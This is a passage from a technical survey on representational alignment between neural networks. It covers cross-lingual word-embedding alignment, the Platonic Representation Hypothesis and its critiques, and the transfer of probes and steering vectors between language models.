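| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The identical words show that a usable rotation existed even for Finnish, Greek and Estonian, and that the adversarial search missed it, although about one run in ten did reach the level of Turkish. More text did not fix the problem, since accuracy for Finnish was still zero with 1.7 billion words. Yet the method translated between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, with 29.6% accuracy.

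Søgaard and colleagues also varied the training texts, using parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia articles and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences each. English and Spanish could be aligned without known word pairs when both models were trained on the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when the kinds of text differed. Using identically spelled words as starting pairs gave decent results in many of the same combinations, so here too the failures were at least partly due to the search.

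Differences in the training algorithm were just as damaging. When the English and Spanish word embeddings were trained with different algorithms, accuracy was at most 0.13%, although the Spanish vectors were good by themselves. Matching can still work despite such differences, at least within one language, as Grave and colleagues showed with English models.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, found that much of the difference behind these failures came from the amount of training and not, as it had seemed, from distant languages organising meaning differently. They fitted orthogonal maps to small dictionaries, which largely removes the search problem. Across languages, the accuracy of alignment from English correlated at 0.72 with the size of the target language's Wikipedia. When they trained a Spanish model on as little text as is available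 for Quechua, an indigenous language of South America, it was as hard to align with English as Quechua was.

With ordinary training, Spanish scored 0.291 higher in mean reciprocal rank than Basque, an unrelated language spoken in the same region. Making the amount of text, the topics and the word endings more alike reduced the gap to 0.129. More than half of the apparent difference between the languages therefore came from data and processing. The rest may reflect the languages themselves.

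### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If undertrained models are hard to align, better-trained models might be easier. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested more generally, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks approach a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's theory that physical things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

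Their argument, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, treats images and texts as different records of the same events. In an ideal model, the dot product of the vectors for events a and b equals their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of two events is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If each occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, the value is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. A photographer and a writer who recorded the same scenes would find the same frequencies. Models trained on their records would then have the same dot products, and an orthogonal matrix would map one model's embeddings exactly onto the other's.

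The formula also shows how a difference in training data can change the geometry. If each event still occurs in 10% of the scenes in a second collection, but both occur together in only 1%, the mutual information falls to zero and the two vectors become perpendicular. The argument also holds only if photographs and texts record the same details, which they usually do not. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects the Platonic hypothesis, partly because the distribution of events is not a representation, so representations could not approach it.

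Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text generally scored higher.

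Jha and colleagues proposed a stronger version, that one can learn to translate between such representations without paired examples. Similar neighbours alone would not guarantee this, because the points in a symmetric cloud could still be matched in more than one way. vec2vec is evidence for the stronger version among text models. Schnaus and colleagues extend the claim to images and texts, but only for coarse similarity.

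### How much of the agreement is due to chance

Larger models can appear more alike even when they are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, having more dimensions raises scores such as CKA when there are few inputs. For two independent round Gaussian clouds with n points in d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, whose variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Second, researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by luck.

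Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belong to their images, and computing the best score again. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with τ = 0.50, for example, becomes 0.20.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between the pair's CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the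 Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The correction weakens the claim that global similarity grows with model size, but it does not show that the models lack global similarity. GeoWarP applies a single rotation to the whole space, which could not bring photographs near suitable captions if the overall arrangements were unrelated. CKA also predicted GeoWarP's success better than shared neighbours did. Raw CKA is most reliable when the inputs far outnumber the dimensions, because chance similarity then has little effect.

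### Neighbours or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison between CKA and shared neighbours changes two things at once. CKA looks at the whole space and depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour score looks at small regions and ignores distances. The paper therefore adds a score that looks at the whole space but ignores distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the least total length, and then counts the links that two trees share.

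On 204 pairs of vision and language models, the tree score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, even after the correction for chance. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that agreement about which inputs are related extends to the whole space. But the tree is not a fully global measure, because if all distances differ, it contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links therefore join nearest neighbours, which could explain much of the correlation.

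The researchers then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models, after rescaling the distances to remove any overall difference in scale. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differed by 10% got a weight of 0.39. The neighbour score kept 39% of its value at this setting and the tree score kept 35%, roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by about 10%. At a setting ten times stricter, both scores kept less than 6% of their value, and their rise with model size became weaker.

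Differences of a tenth rule out an exact isometry, but a rotation could still be useful. The experiments compared language models only with vision and video models, so they do not show how two text models that align well under a rotation would score on the same test. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order such criteria from weak to strict. They note that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the strict end, while the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, a criterion near the weak end.

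### Agreement in larger collections

Even shared neighbours can be a coarse measure. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, so the neighbours can differ even when both are reasonable matches.

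For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the share of common neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection cannot explain the fall by itself. Agreement between image and text models was stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection. Since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is really agreement about broad categories.

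The effect of better language models also depended on the scale of the test, and it disappeared with a million candidates and ten neighbours. In the original test with 1,024 pairs, recent models did not continue the rising trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued it when ranked by text prediction and common sense.

Short captions leave out many details, which might explain the poor agreement on fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues tested this with photographs in 1,000 classes and generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with caption length only up to 100 to 250 words. The rank correlation between the image and text models' distances then reached only 51 to 58% of its level between vision models. CKA, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, reached 83 to 92% of its level between vision models. Agreement was highest,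 at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three strongest components of each space, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

These results help to explain why GeoWarP finds the right kind of scene but rarely the exact caption.

### Models that have read the same web pages

Koepke and colleagues also remark that agreement on broad categories would be expected just from the overlap in the models' internet training data. This is a serious objection to treating the agreement as evidence about the world, because many text models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. Jha and colleagues trained their translator on separate texts, but the embedding models' own training data may still overlap. Some of the vision models tested by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues were versions of CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images.

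The overlap in training data is harmless, and probably helpful, for someone connecting two existing models. It matters for predictions about models with unusual training data, such as one trained only on a hospital's records. Alignment could fail for such a model, as it did for Søgaard and colleagues with unlike texts, although their results with identical words suggest that some common geometry survived.

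The training method can also affect how much models agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model trained to predict embeddings agreed more with image models, by 0.037, than one trained on the same texts to predict the next word. This difference is substantial because ordinary language models score only between 0.09 and 0.16 with the image model DINOv2.

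Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, removed all overlap in text. They generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars with four levels of rules. The two languages in each pair shared the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but had different rules and symbols at the lower levels. They trained a separate model on each language and compared the vectors for translated sentences. The models had similar neighbourhoods in their middle layers, and these were more similar when the languages shared more levels.

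Models can therefore develop similar geometry without training on any of the same text, provided that the same structure underlies their training data. The researchers built that shared structure into this experiment, but how much of it two real collections share still has to be measured.

Doshi and colleagues also trained single models on both languages at once. In these models, the two languages could have similar neighbourhoods without sharing coordinates. The models used the same directions for the same information in both languages only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two.

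## Moving interpretability findings from one model to another

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. For language models, much of it concerns the hidden state, a vector that the model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) and that every layer adds to. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. A probe is a direction w that detects a concept. The dot product h·w tends to be high when the text that produced the hidden state h involves the concept. Adding a steering vector to the hidden state while the model runs changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it more likely to refuse a request or to answer in French.

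Finding these directions takes labelled examples and testing, and researchers have to repeat the work for each new model. A map between two models' hidden states could carry a direction from one to the other, where researchers can test whether it still works for detection or steering. Anyone who can run both models can easily produce paired data, and the maps below are fitted to known pairs. Researchers have tested the unpaired methods mainly on output embeddings of whole inputs.

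### Why the shift drops out

Write the fitted map as F(h) = hA + t, with row vectors as before. Steering replaces h with h + δ. In the target space this becomes a change of

F(h + δ) − F(h) = (h + δ)A + t − (hA + t) = δA

An affine map between two models' activations has a linear part A and a shift t. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the shift cancels and only A is needed to transfer it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses an affine map to steer large models with vectors from small ones, but its formula adds the same t to every concept's vector. Opposite vectors δ and −δ then become δA + t and −δA + t, which are no longer opposite. The error is small only if t is short compared with δA.

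A probe needs the map in the other direction. Suppose that kB + c approximates the source model's hidden state from the target model's hidden state k. The probe's score is then

(kB + c)·w = k·(wBᵀ) + c·w

so the probe becomes wBᵀ in the target model. The constant c·w changes every score equally and does not affect their order. For a rotation Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ and wBᵀ equals wQ, so probes and steering vectors move in the same way. A stretch separates them. Under (x, y) → (2x, y), the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the first coordinate is now twice as large and needs half the weight.

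### Steering with a smaller model's vectors

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted their map to the vectors that models store for individual tokens. A language model has an input embedding and an unembedding vector for each token. The dot product of the unembedding vector and the final hidden state is the token's score as the next token. Some models use the same vector for both.

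Lee and colleagues compared models of different widths within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They computed the cosine between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high for most models in the same family, but low for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models store separate embedding (input) and unembedding (output) vectors, and only the cosines between unembedding vectors correlated well with those from the other models.

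One study transferred steering vectors by fitting a linear map, not necessarily a rotation, to the two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 shared tokens, then applying it to steering vectors taken from inside the source model. The reasoning is that adding a token's unembedding vector to the final hidden state raises that token's score. Layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a vector added earlier can still have this effect at the end.

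Vectors from the 1B- and 3B-parameter Llama 3 models steered the 8B model on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. The test measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour, and the transferred vectors usually had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own vectors. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text from GPT-2 models on 1,199 prompts, usually about as well as the target model's own vector. Models in one family probably share much of their training data, as Lee and colleagues assume, so these conditions favour transfer.

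Strictly, the map is meant for unembedding vectors, which score hidden states by a dot product and so should transform between models as probes do, not as steering vectors do. Using it for steering vectors is safe only if the map is close to a rotation, perhaps with a change of scale, in the directions that matter. The results suggest that this was roughly true within these model families.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted linear maps between hidden states, again without requiring the maps to be rotations. A probe moved from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Vectors that changed the language of a response also transferred between the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few features from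 a large learned list, did not transfer without further training.

### A rotation between model families

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a rotation between models from different families. For each word, they computed a J-lens vector, the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later. They fitted a Procrustes map (semi-orthogonal where the models' widths differed) to the J-lens vectors of 6,000 shared words, then used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model to another.

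A good steering vector should have the right side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared the effects of the transferred vector and the target's own vector on 2,499 other words. These are the rank correlations, averaged over 56 directed pairs of models:

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of J-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
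| Rotation with each space's variances adjusted | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Linear map of J-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map of unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation recovered 92% of what the linear map achieved, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words recovered nothing. Adjusting the variances closed nearly all of the remaining gap, so the linear map's advantage came mostly from stretching the axes.

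Next-word training does not fix the angles between hidden states the way a loss based on embedding dot products does, so there is no obvious reason for a rotation to work here. Murphy and Brostow point to normalisation, in which the layers of these models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before using it. The next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation or uniform change of scale, but generally not for a stretch, which changes the lengths of different states by different factors. This makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it does not explain why two models should have similar angles. Replacing the normalisation in a small vision model also did not make the rotation do worse relative to the linear map.

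The same method worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in a text-only model, rotated it into the embedding space of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. In tests of this kind, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. Vectors transferred from language models to image classifiers that had never seen text had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

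### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probing and steering directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted affine maps to the hidden states of 12,800 neutral texts at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. Each steering vector was the mean hidden state of texts with the concept minus the mean for texts without it. The probes also accounted for how much the texts varied within each group.

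A probe's accuracy was measured as the chance that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing would get 50%. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probes had. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the transferred probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

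The results suggest this difference but don't firmly establish it. The 12 comparisons come from only three models and two concepts, and nine were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The target probes were already close to perfect, which makes their losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in nine comparisons. The maps also predicted hidden states less well for texts about the concepts than for neutral texts, so the maps may have caused some of the loss in steering.

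Probes and steering vectors can differ even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker steered with the best truthfulness probe and got only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means, at the same level of disruption to neutral text. If a probe transfers successfully, that is therefore weak evidence that the same direction will steer the target model.

### Reading one model with another's output layer

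Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, moved whole hidden states instead of single directions. They fitted affine maps, not rotations, from one model's final hidden states to another's, then passed the mapped states to the second model's output layer. Because models often split the same text into different tokens, they paired tokens by where each token ended in the text.

On 100 multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored 58% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70%. Qwen's hidden states scored 68% when passed to Llama's output layer, which kept most of Qwen's advantage. Llama's hidden states scored 48% with Qwen's output layer. When the combined models wrote longer text, its quality depended heavily on whether the two models split text into the same tokens. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of matching tokens had a correlation of 0.90 with text quality.

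When Gorbett and Jana mapped states between middle layers, accuracy was zero. They conclude that the compatibility belongs to the output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning. The conclusion about reasoning is sensible, but the test is weak evidence on whether middle layers can be aligned. They sent the mapped states straight to an output layer that normally receives only final states, and the target's own middle-layer states might be no more accurate under the same test. Murphy and Brostow transferred directions near the middle of their models, as did Sadeghi and Becker.

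### What a successful transfer shows

If a transferred vector steers the target model, the map has produced a direction that affects the target's later layers. The two models may still compute the concept differently. For example, one could classify a review's sentiment by counting positive words and the other by following the review's argument, yet both could store the result along corresponding directions. Steering bypasses the computation that normally produces the result, so it cannot reveal this difference.

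Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that model stitching can succeed even when two networks represent different information. Stitching feeds one network's internal vectors through a fitted map into the later layers of another. It worked between networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even between clustered random noise and an image classifier. Noise can work because a linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points, including points that the classifier recognises as the ten digits. The classifier then labels every cluster correctly, although the noise contains no information about digits. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such misleading results to standard stitching not accounting for which changes to an input each model ignores.

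This problem affects the steering experiments less when the map was fitted without the concept being tested. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their map to neutral text without labels, and Murphy and Brostow tested words with different stems from those used in the fitting. A map that had only memorised its training pairs would fail these tests. The results are good evidence of shared geometry, but not of shared computation.

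Some of that geometry may reflect a shared vocabulary. The linear map of unembedding vectors in Murphy and Brostow's comparison reached 0.68 without using any intermediate layers. In earlier layers, at 20 to 33% of the models' depth, it reached only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for J-lens vectors. The models therefore share more than the arrangement of their output words. To show that they also reach their answers in the same way, researchers would have to find corresponding intermediate steps and check that disrupting them has the same effects in both models.

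### Can a round trip reveal missing concepts?

One proposed way to compare models is to map vectors from model A into model B's space and back. If the round trip loses some concepts, B may lack them.

This round-trip test fails completely for a rotation Q. Since hQQᵀ = h, every vector returns unchanged, even if Q was fitted to random noise. A semi-orthogonal map into a narrower model does lose some directions, but B's smaller width is enough to cause that. vec2vec's cycle-consistency loss creates a related problem, because the translator can learn to preserve details that B never represents. Model B never processes the input during the round trip, so the result reflects the maps more than it reflects B.

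Mapping A's vectors to B and back with two separately fitted regressions is more informative. The round trip multiplies each coordinate by r², where r is its correlation with its counterpart in B, as with the forward and backward least-squares scales for noisy pairs. A coordinate with r = 0.9 keeps 81% of its size, and one with r = 0.2 keeps only 4%, so directions of A that B's vectors do not predict disappear. A simpler test that gives the same information is to run the same inputs through both models, predict A's hidden states from B's, and examine the prediction errors.

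A large remainder does not prove that B lacks a concept. B may represent it in another layer or in a nonlinear form, the remainder may be noise, or a ridge penalty may have suppressed a direction with little variance. The comparison can suggest concepts to investigate, and a probe trained directly on B's hidden states can then test for them. Pairs of inputs that A separates but B maps to the same vector would be stronger evidence that B lacks a concept.

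### Neurons have meaningful axes

Rotating a language model's hidden states doesn't change its output if the weights that read and write them are rotated to match. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates and applies a nonlinear function to it. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, however, rotating the neurons' activations generally changes the output, even if the surrounding weights are rotated to match.

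ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can give different results depending on whether a rotation comes before or after it. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that anticlockwise by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the neurons' inputs and reversing the rotation after ReLU can therefore change the result. Reordering the neurons gives the same result before or after ReLU.

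Many researchers doubted that the neurons' axes make sense to people, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

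Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model chosen for each token, which raised its loss by just 2.9%. A follow-up by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so its behaviour is harder to explain completely, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

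A map between hidden states can still transfer part of what a neuron does. A neuron's input weights act like a probe, and its output is its activation times a fixed vector, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) call the neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The rules above can transfer both sets of weights to another model, but that model may have no single neuron with the same function. Murphy and Brostow cite early comparisons of networks trained from different random starts, in which individual neurons rarely matched one to one, although groups of them spanned shared subspaces. A rotation fitted to neuron activations can align such subspaces, but it maps each neuron to a mixture of many. Finding individual counterparts requires matching neurons one to one, as in linear assignment, and allowing some to remain unmatched.
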